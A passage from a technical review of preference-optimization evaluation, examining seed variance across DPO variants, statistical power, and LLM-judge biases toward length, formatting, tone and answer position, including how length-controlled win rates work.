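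Both teams sampled answers from the model and had ArmoRM pick the best and worst, but Xu and colleagues took their prompts from HelpSteer2, while Jian and Yang took theirs from UltraFeedback. Xu and colleagues also trained for two epochs instead of one, with a tenth of the learning rate and a $\beta$ of 0.01 instead of 0.1. A low $\beta$ lets the model drift further from its starting point, while a low learning rate keeps it closer, so it is hard to tell which difference mattered.

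Scoring conventions could explain part of the gap. IFEval checks instructions such as word limits, and its score can be the share of individual instructions followed or the share of prompts on which the model followed every instruction. The second score is lower, and neither paper states which it uses. The BBH baselines agree to within about a point at all three model sizes, so the papers seem to report scores on the same scale. But the IFEval convention can't explain why MATH is 3% in one paper and 19.5% in the other.

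The most likely explanation is that Xu and colleagues' DPO run damaged a model that could already follow instructions and solve problems, and KLDPO avoided the damage. Training with DPO for two more epochs lowered the model's IFEval score from 62% to 53%, a change almost as large as KLDPO's lead. Avoiding such damage is useful, but a gentler DPO recipe might do the same. The model's score before preference training would help settle this, but neither paper reports it.

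KLDPO compares better with DPO on the smaller models. Its best IFEval scores are 74% with LLaMA-3.2-3B and 56% with LLaMA-3.2-1B, against 61.5% and 51.3% for Jian and Yang's DPO. The 3B lead is too large to be sampling noise, though the scoring convention could account for some of it. WDPO's small advantage is less stable. With the 1B model, it scored 1 to 4 points above DPO in Xu and colleagues' test and 3.4 points below in Jian and Yang's, and neither difference is clearly larger than sampling noise.

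TPO leads by 4.2 points on IFEval with the 8B model, its largest lead in the three settings. This lead is 1.7 standard errors if the errors are independent, or 2.3 if the scores have a correlation of 0.5 across prompts.

### The case for and against these measures

These tests can be much more precise than a typical win rate. Scoring an answer with a small reward model takes little compute, and measuring preference accuracy doesn't require generating new answers. At 85% accuracy on 2,000 pairs, the standard error is 0.8 points, compared with 1.8 for a win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval. The experimenters can also repeat the test for many preferences and groups. Since they define the new preferences, they don't have to guess whether a judge shares them.

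But a precise score is of little use if it doesn't measure what people care about. A model could earn a high anger score by writing the same furious sentence after every prompt. Preference accuracy can't detect bad writing. Reward scores and LLM judges can also disagree about generated answers, as they did about DPO-PRO in Kim and colleagues' noise-free test.

Fixed-answer benchmarks use neither an LLM judge nor a reward model, but the correct answer to a mathematics problem stays the same when preferences change. KLDPO's higher leaderboard scores may therefore reflect better training, but they are not direct evidence of robustness to preference shift.

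## What repeated training runs show

A standard error computed over test prompts measures uncertainty only for the specific models a team trained. Repeating the same recipe with another random seed produces a different model with a somewhat different win rate. If each method is trained only once, readers can't tell whether a higher win rate comes from a better loss function or a lucky seed.

### What a seed changes

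The seed fixes the random choices in training. The most important is usually the order of the preference pairs, since each update changes the effect of later ones. Many teams save memory with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. The seed then sets the starting values of the added weights. It also determines which connections dropout switches off at each step to reduce overfitting. In online methods, where the model generates new answers during training, the seed affects those answers and therefore the training data.

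More test prompts can't remove this variation. Every trained model has a true win rate, the one it would have on unlimited prompts, and a larger test measures that figure more precisely. But a claim about a method concerns the average over all the models that the recipe could produce, and one run supplies only one of them. With $k$ runs of each method and $n$ shared prompts, the variance of the difference between two average win rates is roughly

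$$\text{Var}(\hat R - \hat D) = \frac{2\sigma_s^2}{k} + \frac{\sigma_D^2}{n}$$

where $\sigma_s$ is the standard deviation (SD) of the true win rate between runs and $\sigma_D$ is the SD of the prompt-by-prompt difference between two models. The second term is slightly too large when $k$ is above 1, because each extra run also brings fresh answers.

Suppose $\sigma_s$ is 2 points and each method gets one run on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, with the usual correlation of 0.5. The seed term of the variance is 8 and the prompt term is 3.1, so the standard error is 3.3 points and the minimum detectable difference is 9.3, up from 4.9 without seed variance. Using ten times as many prompts would lower it only to 8.1, while five runs of each method on the original prompts would lower it to 6.1. Measuring a robustness gain involves four trained models instead of two, which doubles the seed term. With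 one run per condition, the minimum detectable gain is 13 points, up from 7 without seed variance.

### Twenty variants with five seeds each

For *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained plain DPO and 19 variants five times each. Every run started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and used the same code, data and optimizer, so only the loss differed. The preference pairs came from the model's own answers to the training problems of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. Li measured exact-match accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 held-out problems, with no LLM judge and no random sampling of answers. Li ran each variant with its published default settings and compared its accuracy with DPO's in a t-test. Because of the 19 comparisons, a difference counted as significant only if $p < 0.05/19 = 0.0026$.

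| Variant | Mean accuracy (%) | SD | Difference from DPO | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 53.89 | 0.60 | 4.12 | 0.013 |
| DPOP | 53.62 | 1.80 | 3.85 | 0.019 |
| SPPO | 52.60 | 1.45 | 2.84 | 0.052 |
| IPO | 52.36 | 0.75 | 2.59 | 0.061 |
| CalDPO | 52.16 | 1.58 | 2.40 | 0.093 |
| CPO | 51.43 | 1.57 | 1.67 | 0.22 |
| GPO | 50.98 | 2.41 | 1.21 | 0.44 |
| RobustDPO | 50.89 | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.44 |
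| cDPO | 50.72 | 1.89 | 0.96 | 0.49 |
| KTO | 50.48 | 2.11 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Hinge | 49.87 | 2.43 | 0.11 | 0.94 |
| DPO | 49.76 | 2.27 | | |
| ODPO | 48.37 | 3.20 | -1.39 | 0.45 |
| APO | 48.07 | 2.73 | -1.70 | 0.32 |
| EXO | 47.52 | 2.92 | -2.24 | 0.21 |
| FocalPO | 47.04 | 3.27 | -2.73 | 0.17 |
| RDPO | 46.79 | 2.47 | -2.97 | 0.084 |
| BetaDPO | 45.75 | 4.31 | -4.02 | 0.11 |
| AlphaPO | 41.68 | 5.13 | -8.08 | 0.020 |
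| SimPO | 38.23 | 2.12 | -11.54 | <0.0001 |

Only SimPO's difference from DPO remained significant after the correction. SimPO, which drops the reference model and averages the reward over an answer's length, scored 11.5 points lower than DPO. RobustDPO's lead of 1.1 points has a 95% confidence interval from about -2 to +4, and cDPO's is almost the same. It is unclear which published method RobustDPO refers to, because Li describes it as distributionally robust, which would fit either Dr. DPO or KLDPO, while the name would also fit rDPO. The study has no label-noise condition, so the leads of RobustDPO and cDPO on the original labels don't show robustness gains.

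Four of the 19 differences pass the 5% threshold, and chance alone would produce about one, so the losses probably differ somewhat. ORPO's lead is plausible because ORPO adds supervised training on the preferred answers, and supervised training alone scored about 54% in Li's main comparison at this model size. However, all 19 comparisons use the same DPO average, which has a standard error of 1 point. If DPO's five runs scored low by chance, every variant looks better relative to DPO than it is.

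### How small an effect five runs can detect

Li writes that five seeds give 80% power to detect effects of 1 point or more, which the paper equates with a Cohen's $d$ (the difference divided by the SD) of 0.8. At an SD of 2.2, which is typical of DPO and RobustDPO, a 1-point effect is a $d$ of only 0.45. The chance of detecting it with five runs per arm is about 10%, and even a $d$ of 0.8 has a chance of only about 20%. Ignoring prompt noise, the minimum detectable difference with five runs per arm is

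$$2.8 \times 2.2 \times \sqrt{2/5} \approx 3.9 \text{ points}$$

and the number of runs per arm needed for a 1-point effect is

$$k = 2\left(\frac{2.8 \times 2.2}{1}\right)^2 \approx 76$$

Both figures are slightly optimistic because a t-test must also estimate the SD from the same five runs. This raises the detectable difference to about 4.5 points, and correcting for 19 comparisons raises it further.

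So the study can't support Li's conclusion that the choice of loss makes a difference of only about 1 point. A variant that was 3 points better than DPO would usually have failed this test. The result still counts against papers that claim a similar lead from a single run, because two runs of the same loss can easily differ by that much.

### When the seeds changed nothing

After the experiments, Li discovered a bug that made every run shuffle the training data with the same seed. PyTorch's DistributedSampler, which does the shuffling, uses seed 0 unless the program passes it another one, and Li's program didn't. In the main comparison, three DPO runs assigned different seeds all scored exactly 51.18%. In the 20-variant study, 12 variants had byte-identical final losses across all five seeds.

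This appears to conflict with the table, where no variant has an SD below 0.6. Identical training should produce identical models, and identical models that always choose the most probable token should score the same. Li does not name the 12 variants or explain why their accuracies varied. If the variation came from the evaluation, the SDs for those variants do not include seed variance, and the t-tests treated copies of one run as five independent runs. The figure of 76 runs depends on the reported SDs, so it may also be unreliable.

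Fortunately, Li fixed the bug and retrained five methods with three working seeds each.

| Method | Original score | Mean after the fix | SD after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 54.66 | 54.36 | 0.7 |
| IPO | 52.39 | 52.24 | 0.3 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.15 | 2.2 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.08 | 0.7 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 38.67 | 2.2 |

The SDs here are larger than Li's because they divide by one less than the number of runs, whereas Li's divide by the number of runs. Pooling the five methods gives an SD of 1.5 points, so detecting a 1-point effect takes about 34 runs per arm. A single run can also be misleading. DPO's original score was 2.1 points above its later average, and SimPO's was 4.8 points above.

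Three runs are too few to tell whether DPO's true SD is closer to 0.7 or to the 2.3 from the larger study. They are also too few to tell whether training two methods with the same seeds cancels some of the noise, as giving them the same prompts does. Shared seeds would help if an unlucky data order hurt every loss alike. Across the three seeds, DPO's accuracy has a correlation of 0.85 with KTO's and -0.98 with SimPO's, but three points can produce almost any correlation by chance.

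### Rankings at other model sizes

Li claims that the ranking of methods reverses with scale. SimPO trailed DPO by 10 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by 8 at 3 billion, then led by 85.8% to 83.9% at 7 billion. Supervised fine-tuning was the best of the fixed-dataset methods at the smaller sizes, but at 7 billion it scored less than a point above the untrained model. Li tested no robust variants at 7 billion.

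SimPO's 2-point lead over DPO at that size is weak evidence. The seeds had no effect in those runs either, so each score amounts to a single run, and the lead is well within the variation between seeds at 1.5 billion parameters. The lead also depends on how strictly the program checks the answer's format. Under a lenient rule that accepts the right number in any format, SimPO scores 81.0% and DPO 85.0%. SimPO trails DPO at all three sizes under this rule, by about 7, 2 and 4 points. Format can make a large difference to scores. Before preference training, the 3-billion model scored 63% under the lenient rule and 11% under the strict one.

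Seed variance may also change with model size. Li's two working DPO runs at 3 billion parameters scored 16.5% and 12.4%. Li interprets this gap as greater instability, but two runs are too few to establish that.

### Studies with smaller spreads

Some papers report much steadier results. *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (Mohsin, Umer and Fox, 2026) describes a method, CU-DPO, that trains models on graded scores instead of yes-or-no preferences. It compares CU-DPO with ordinary DPO on seven models and three mathematics tests, using three seeds. All 42 standard deviations across seeds were between 0.3 and 0.5 points. CU-DPO led by 4.5 to 5.6 points, so its advantage looks about ten times as large as the noise. The seed controlled the order of the data and the pairs, and the starting weights of one added layer.

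Those spreads are suspiciously small for tests of 150 problems, where each problem is worth 0.67 points. If runs differ at random, some differences cancel, but an SD of 0.4 points would still mean that two runs disagree on fewer than one problem on average. Averaging many answers to each problem could reduce the spread, but other figures don't fit the test either. The untrained model's score of 64.2%, from one fixed answer per problem, is impossible with 150 problems, because 96 correct answers make 64.0% and 97 make 64.7%. Mohsin and colleagues also report $p < 0.0001$ for every comparison, but with three runs their largest t-statistic, 18.64, gives a $p$ of about 0.003. Using these spreads to plan other experiments would be risky.

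A better example of a small spread, this one in judged win rates, comes from *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li et al., 2024). The paper introduced SamPO, a DPO variant that discourages long-windedness by computing the reward from the same number of randomly chosen tokens in each answer. Iterative SamPO, run on Llama 3 8B with three seeds, had AlpacaEval 2 win rates of 30.7%, 29.7% and 30.0%, an SD of 0.5. The length-controlled win rates, which adjust for longer answers, had an SD of 0.6, and accuracy on GSM8K had an SD of 0.2. Plain DPO, run once, had a win rate of 23.3%, so iterative SamPO's lead of almost 7 points is unlikely to come from the seed.

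However, Lu and colleagues call these "sampling seeds", so the seed may have changed only which tokens SamPO picked, while the data order stayed fixed. Three runs are also too few to estimate an SD precisely. A 95% interval for the true SD runs from about half the estimate to six times it, here from 0.3 to 3.2 points. The experiment is therefore compatible with both very stable training and an SD like the one in Li's larger study.

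### Seed variance in judged win rates

The judged label-noise experiments don't report the spread between training runs, so the most useful direct measurements come from research on whether developers should choose training pairs carefully or at random. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied this in online DPO, where the model writes several answers to each prompt and a judge labels selected pairs. Its active method chose prompts on which the model was uncertain and pairs with a large difference in implicit reward. The study trained every version with three seeds and measured its win rate against the supervised model it started from. In the table, the judge that scored the win rates also labelled the training pairs, and SDs are in brackets.

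| Training data and model | Judge | Random pairs | Actively chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7 (0.1) | 49.0 (0.9) |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1 (2.7) | 51.6 (1.4) |
| UltraFeedback, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4 (1.3) | 49.1 (1.5) |
| HH harmlessness, Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5 (2.9) | 78.5 (5.2) |
| HH harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1 (1.2) | 66.4 (1.0) |
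| HH harmlessness, Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5 (2.2) | 65.1 (3.1) |

Random selection won all six comparisons, by 3 to 19 points, so three runs can be enough when the effect is large. The individual SDs range from 0.1 to 5.2 points, roughly the spread expected when each is estimated from three runs. The pooled SD is 2.4 points. With that SD, the minimum detectable difference is 9 points when comparing single runs and 5.4 points with three runs per method, not counting noise from the choice of prompts.

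Some of the 2.4 points probably comes from the test itself, because each new run also produces new answers. Oh and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used. If they used 500, and the models' chances of winning on those prompts were spread evenly between 0 and 1, answer sampling alone would give an SD of 1.8 points, leaving an SD of about 1.5 for real differences between the trained models.

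Runs can also fail outright. When DeBERTa, a small reward model, both labeled the training pairs and judged the outputs, Llama-3.2-3B trained on random harmlessness pairs had an average win rate of 73.7% with an SD of 38.7, which is what two runs at 96% and one at 29% would produce. Its average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by 11.5 points, also with a very large spread. With actively chosen pairs, the SD of the win rate was only 0.3, an advantage that a single run could easily have missed. In another case, a Gemma-2B model collapsed and returned only empty answers, but its win rate under a different reward model stayed above 70%.

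A paper can repeat training and still omit the spread from its judged results. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, show five-seed error bars for DPO and their own method on mathematics tests, but none for their judged results, which include a claimed 1.9-point lead over KTO in length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, recommend several seeds for methods that optimize win rate directly, a group that excludes DPO. Oh and colleagues' results suggest that DPO, at least in its online form, also needs several seeds.

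### Why the spreads differ

The seeds in these studies didn't all change the same things. In online DPO, a seed can change the training answers as well as the order of the data, while in SamPO's test it may have changed only the choice of tokens. The amount a model learns probably also affects how much its runs differ. Li's 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 31% to about 50% on GSM8K, which leaves plenty of room for runs to end with different scores. SamPO's Llama model started at 75% and gained less than 3 points.

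An occasional bad run can account for most of the SD between runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Greek, with supervised training rather than preference optimization. Three runs that differed only in their seed had accuracies of 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, an SD of 4.4 points. The 7.7-point range was larger than any data or recipe effect they had measured, and it invalidated five conclusions they had already written down. In the bad run, 41% of answers lacked the requested final line, compared with 10% and 3% in the others. The language and length of the model's reasoning barely changed.

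That case suggests why GSM8K spreads might overstate the variation in win rates. One change in formatting can turn hundreds of correct answers into failures under exact matching, while a judge that reads the whole answer may score them almost the same. But judges may respond to other features of the answers that vary between runs, and the direct evidence doesn't show that win rates are steadier. In SamPO's test, the win rate varied about twice as much as GSM8K accuracy across the same three runs, and Oh and colleagues' pooled SD is close to the typical figure in Li's 20-variant study.

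The spread between runs depends more on the task than on whether a judge scores it. At 1.5 billion parameters, the gap between Li's best and worst methods was 19 points on GSM8K, the training task, but only 0.5 points on both MATH and general reasoning. If the choice of loss makes almost no difference outside the training task, the choice of seed may not either. Papers on robust DPO usually test chat models on prompts similar to the training prompts, so a larger spread between seeds is more likely. An SD of 1.5 to 2.5 points is a reasonable guess for them, though a given recipe could easily fall outside that range.

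### How many runs a robustness gain needs

The table shows the number of runs needed per method for other SDs and leads, using the same calculation and rounding up. The calculation excludes prompt noise. Detecting a robustness gain takes twice as many runs in each of its four conditions.

| SD between runs | Lead of 1 point | Lead of 2 points | Lead of 5 points | Robustness gain of 2 points | Robustness gain of 5 points |
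|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (SamPO's seed test) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1.5 (Li, working seeds) | 36 | 9 | 2 | 18 | 3 |
| 2.2 (Li, DPO and RobustDPO) | 76 | 19 | 4 | 38 | 7 |
| 4.4 (Greek fine-tuning) | 304 | 76 | 13 | 152 | 25 |

The smallest entries are too low, because a single run can't be used to estimate the SD. The first entry in the 1.5 row is slightly higher than the 34 runs above because the SD was rounded.

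If single-run win rates vary by 2.2 points, ROPO's 22-point robustness gain on TL;DR with Llama-2 is still 3.7 standard errors from zero, but its average gain of 4.1 points on AlpacaEval falls to about 1.5 standard errors from zero.

Repeated runs are affordable for small models. According to Li, one DPO run on a single H100 GPU takes 20 minutes for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and six hours for a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA. At Li's price of $3 per GPU-hour, the 152 runs needed to detect a 2-point robustness gain in the larger model would cost about $2,700, plus the cost of judging the answers.

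## Judges' preferences for length, style and position

More prompts and training runs make a win rate more precise, but they don't correct the judge's biases. If a robust variant writes longer answers than DPO and the judge favours long answers, the variant will lead in every repetition. Researchers measure such biases by changing one feature of an answer and checking whether the verdict changes.

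### Changing one feature of an answer

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early tests of position and length bias in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. To test position bias, they had GPT-3.5 answer each MT-Bench question twice and showed the two similar answers to a judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%, and most inconsistent verdicts favored the answer shown first. To test length bias, they took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and inserted a reworded copy of the list before the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

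Newer judges behave quite differently. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested five judges from 2026 and two older ones. To test for position bias, they swapped the order of the answers in 439 pairs and counted how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. To test for length bias, they used 500 mathematics and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other, and padded one of the two with redundant sentences. Accuracy in the table is the percentage of verdicts for the clearer answer.

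| Judge | Verdicts changed by order, per 100 | Accuracy, no padding | Accuracy, worse answer padded | Accuracy, better answer padded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 37 | 86 | 72 | 95 |
| GPT-4o | 21 | 99 | 97 | 95 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3 | 94 | 98 | 75 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 3 | 97 | 98 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 96 | 97 | 85 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6 | 97 | 98 | 87 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6 | 98 | 99 | 81 |

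GPT-3.5 Turbo favours padded answers, while the 2026 judges mark them down, which lowers their accuracy by 10 to 19 points when the better answer is the padded one. Part of this penalty may be justified, because the two answers differed only in clarity and padding makes an answer less clear.

Preference-trained models usually add both words and content, whereas padding adds only words. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) used 50 pairs in which one answer elaborated on the other, making it about 2.8 times as long without adding facts. Other pairs presented the same content once in markdown, with headings and lists, and once in plain prose. The scores below are the share of verdicts for the longer or formatted version minus the share for the other, so zero means no preference.

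| Judge | Longer over shorter | Markdown over plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | -0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -0.12 | +0.68 |

With 50 pairs, a length score has a standard error of up to 0.14, so only the first two clearly differ from zero. The preference for markdown is stronger and more widespread. Two people who compared 30 of the formatting pairs chose markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it 73% to 97% of the time. Two raters is a very small sample, but the gap is large. Having the judge reason step by step before its verdict reduced the markdown score from 0.68 to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

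Tone can matter even more, at least in extreme cases. When Lukassen and colleagues gave the better answer a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone, the median accuracy of the 2026 judges fell from 97% to 30%. These rewrites were often absurd for a mathematics answer and may have hurt clarity, so they are weak evidence about ordinary differences between two chat models. A confident tone is a more realistic worry. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tests 12 biases, apparently including assertiveness, and finds even strong judges such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet highly susceptible to several. That doesn't establish how much a confident tone alone affects their judgments.

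### Position bias

The best judges of 2026 have little position bias, but many experiments use cheaper or older ones. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reversed the order of the answers in 1,120 pairs and got inconsistent verdicts on 25% with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44% with Qwen3-4B and 76% with Llama 3 8B. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the inconsistency rate was 32% for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 12–15% for the much stronger MiniMax models.

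The direction of a judge's position bias can change with the task. GPT-4o-mini, which Kim and colleagues used to judge DPO-PRO, favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026). On SummEval, a collection of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 329 pairs on which GPT-4o-mini's verdict depended on the order, and on 273 of them it chose whichever answer came second. A correction based on the position bias in one dataset could therefore increase the bias on another.

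Some published figures on position bias are misleading. Soumik reports a bias of at most 0.04 for all five judges, but the test used identical answers and allowed ties, so it could miss a strong bias. All the judges that Zheng and colleagues tested declared a tie when two answers were identical, even Claude-v1, which chose the first answer regardless of order on 75% of pairs that were only similar. *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that a test can also overstate position bias, by as much as 42 points, if it reads the verdict from the probabilities of the judge's first token instead of letting the judge write its answer.

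Randomizing the order stops position bias from favouring either model, but it also shrinks the measured gap between them. Suppose position alone decides the verdict on 30% of prompts. Those verdicts become random, so a true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5, and detecting it takes about twice as many prompts. The gap probably shrinks less in practice, because position tends to decide the pairs that the judge can't tell apart anyway. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), verdicts that changed with the order had matched the correct answer only 47% to 51% of the time, compared with 60% to 69% for verdicts that stayed the same. Judging each pair in both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie gives the same expected win rate with less noise, but takes twice as many judgments.

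### How a loss function changes answer length

Order is under the experimenter's control, but length and style come from the trained model. DPO's implicit reward is a sum over the $T$ tokens of an answer:

$$\hat r(x,y) = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before $y_t$. Lu and colleagues argue that this makes the loss depend on length. Suppose training has made every token of both answers slightly more probable, so that each log ratio is 0.05, and $\beta$ is 0.1. A preferred answer of 300 tokens then has a reward of 1.5 and a rejected answer of 100 tokens has 0.5. The model gives the label a probability of 73%, although it has learned nothing about which content is better. If the preferred answer is the short one, the probability is 27%.

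Lu and colleagues conclude that DPO overestimates the reward of long preferred answers and that these pairs therefore contribute more to the gradient. That inference isn't quite right, because a larger reward margin reduces a pair's weight in the gradient. But a long answer also contributes more token terms, which could more than offset the lower weight. *RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024) divides each answer's reward by its length, which scales down the gradient from long answers, and reports consistently shorter outputs than with plain DPO.

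An experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the idea that the loss is partly responsible. They trained Tulu2-13B on two subsets of UltraFeedback, one in which the preferred answer was always longer and one in which it was always shorter. With DPO, the average score on five benchmarks was 51.0 after training on the "longer" subset and 40.6 after training on the "shorter" one. With SamPO, which counts the same number of tokens from each answer, the scores were 50.8 and 49.7.

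How much DPO lengthens answers depends on the starting model. The table shows the average answer length in tokens, the raw AlpacaEval 2 win rate and the length-controlled (LC) win rate after training on the full UltraFeedback dataset. BCO is a DPO variant designed to handle noisy preference pairs.

| Method | Tulu2-13B: tokens | Raw | LC | Llama 3 8B: tokens | Raw | LC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
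| Before training | 262 | 5.1 | 10.0 | 421 | 22.6 | 22.9 |
| DPO | 372 | 10.7 | 15.0 | 422 | 23.3 | 23.2 |
| BCO | 316 | 9.1 | 13.3 | 421 | 24.7 | 24.8 |
| DPO with a length penalty | 250 | 7.5 | 13.4 | 377 | 24.0 | 27.4 |
| SamPO | 339 | 11.8 | 17.6 | 375 | 29.0 | 32.0 |
| Iterative SamPO | 347 | 14.6 | 17.5 | 377 | 30.7 | 35.1 |

DPO made Tulu2's answers 42% longer and left Llama 3's unchanged. BCO lengthened Tulu2's answers by about half as much as DPO did.

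Any robust loss could have a similar side effect, because it changes how far each training step moves the model. If DPO adds 110 tokens, a variant that moves the model half as far may add about 55, regardless of how it handles wrong labels. Formatting can change in the same way if lists and headings are more common in the preferred answers.

Shorter answers can also win. On the HH dataset, a small model trained with SimPO averaged 15 tokens per answer and beat the supervised model it started from 79% of the time, with GPT-4 as the judge. DPO averaged 250 tokens and won 74%. One of SimPO's answers was "Sure!" where the dataset's preferred answer offered to send the links. So whether length helps or hurts has to be checked for each judge and dataset.

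### What a small bias is worth

It takes very little bias to produce a typical robustness gain. Suppose a model's answers have a feature that raises the judge's log-odds of choosing them by 0.1. A win rate of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the new win rate is

$$\sigma(0.1) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-0.1}} = 52.5\%$$

The bias has added 2.5 points. At another win rate $p$, a small shift $b$ adds about $b\,p(1-p)$, so a shift of 0.1 adds 1.6 points at 80% and 0.9 at 90%. These figures assume the same chance of winning on every prompt. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the shift adds only 1.7 points to a 50% win rate, because it makes little difference on prompts where the outcome is nearly certain.

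*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) describes a version of AlpacaEval that compares each answer with a GPT-4 answer of similar length, matched in steps of 200 words. Hu and colleagues tested Tulu 2 models before and after DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge. At 13 billion parameters, DPO raised the win rate by 6.5 points against the usual comparison answers and by 5.1 points against the length-matched ones.

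Matching answers for length cut DPO's gain in log-odds from 0.98 to 0.55. The reduction looks modest in percentage points because the matched win rates started from a higher level, where the same shift in log-odds is worth more points. The DPO model's answers were 84 words longer, so each 0.1 of the reduction corresponds to about 20 words. The figure is nearly the same for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 30 words for the 70-billion-parameter model. This is a rough estimate for one judge from 2023, and the matched answers may differ from the usual ones in more than length.

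### Length-controlled win rates

Dubois and colleagues designed the LC win rate to estimate how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The probability that model $m$ beats baseline $b$ on prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{L_m - L_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

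- **Model term:** $\theta_m - \theta_b$ is the overall difference in strength.
- **Length term:** $L_m$ and $L_b$ are the lengths of the two answers and $s$ is the standard deviation of their difference. The function tanh levels off, so a huge difference in length counts for little more than a large one. The coefficient $\phi_m$ measures how strongly the verdicts on this model follow length.
- **Prompt term:** $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the prompt, and $\psi_m - \psi_b$ is how differently the two models respond to difficulty.

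Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each prompt with a joint fit to all models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients to each model separately, so that adding a model doesn't change earlier scores. To get the length-controlled (LC) win rate, they set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts. For example, if $\phi_m = 0.6$, the other two terms are zero and an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term is $0.6 \times \tanh(1) = 0.46$. The predicted chance of winning is then 61%, which falls to 50% when the length term is set to zero.

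The correction makes the benchmark much harder to game. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate against its own ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its LC win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across the models they tested, the correction reduced the normalized standard deviation of win rates over such instructions from 25% to 10%.

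The rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena rose with the correction from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. This increase is less certain, with a $p$-value of 0.07. The models also varied widely in quality, so the increase is little evidence that the correction helps to separate two variants trained from the same model.

### When length control removes a real gain

The correction treats the whole effect of length as bias, but some better answers need more words. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-4 three instructions and had people and a GPT-4 judge compare the resulting answers with GPT-4's ordinary ones. The table shows the win rates.

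| Instruction | Human raters | Raw | LC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Be detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

Human raters saw a gain of almost 17 points from the last instruction, and length control removed all of it. The raw win rates stayed within about 5 points of the human ones. People may favour long answers too, but a developer trying to predict users' preferences would have done better here without the correction. This need not contradict the Chatbot Arena result, because length control may help when some models are wordy by habit and hurt when a model adds useful content.

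A related problem is that $\phi_m$ is estimated from differences between prompts. If a model writes more on subjects it knows well, the regression will attribute some of its knowledge to length. If its answers are always longer than the baseline's by the same amount, the regression can't separate length from strength. Dubois and colleagues add a weak penalty on $\phi_m$, so that the ambiguous part is assigned to the model term. The penalty also limits how much someone can raise the LC win rate by cutting most answers down to a few characters. Answers cut this way won 3.7% of raw comparisons, but their LC win rate was 25.9% without the penalty and 12.2% with it.

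Because each model gets its own coefficient, the length correction can change the gap between two models with answers of nearly equal length. On Tulu2, iterative SamPO led SamPO by 2.8 points in raw win rate but trailed by 0.1 after length control, although its answers were only 8 tokens longer on average. It is hard to say which figure is closer to the truth. A lead that appears in both the raw and the length-controlled win rate is more convincing than a lead in only one.

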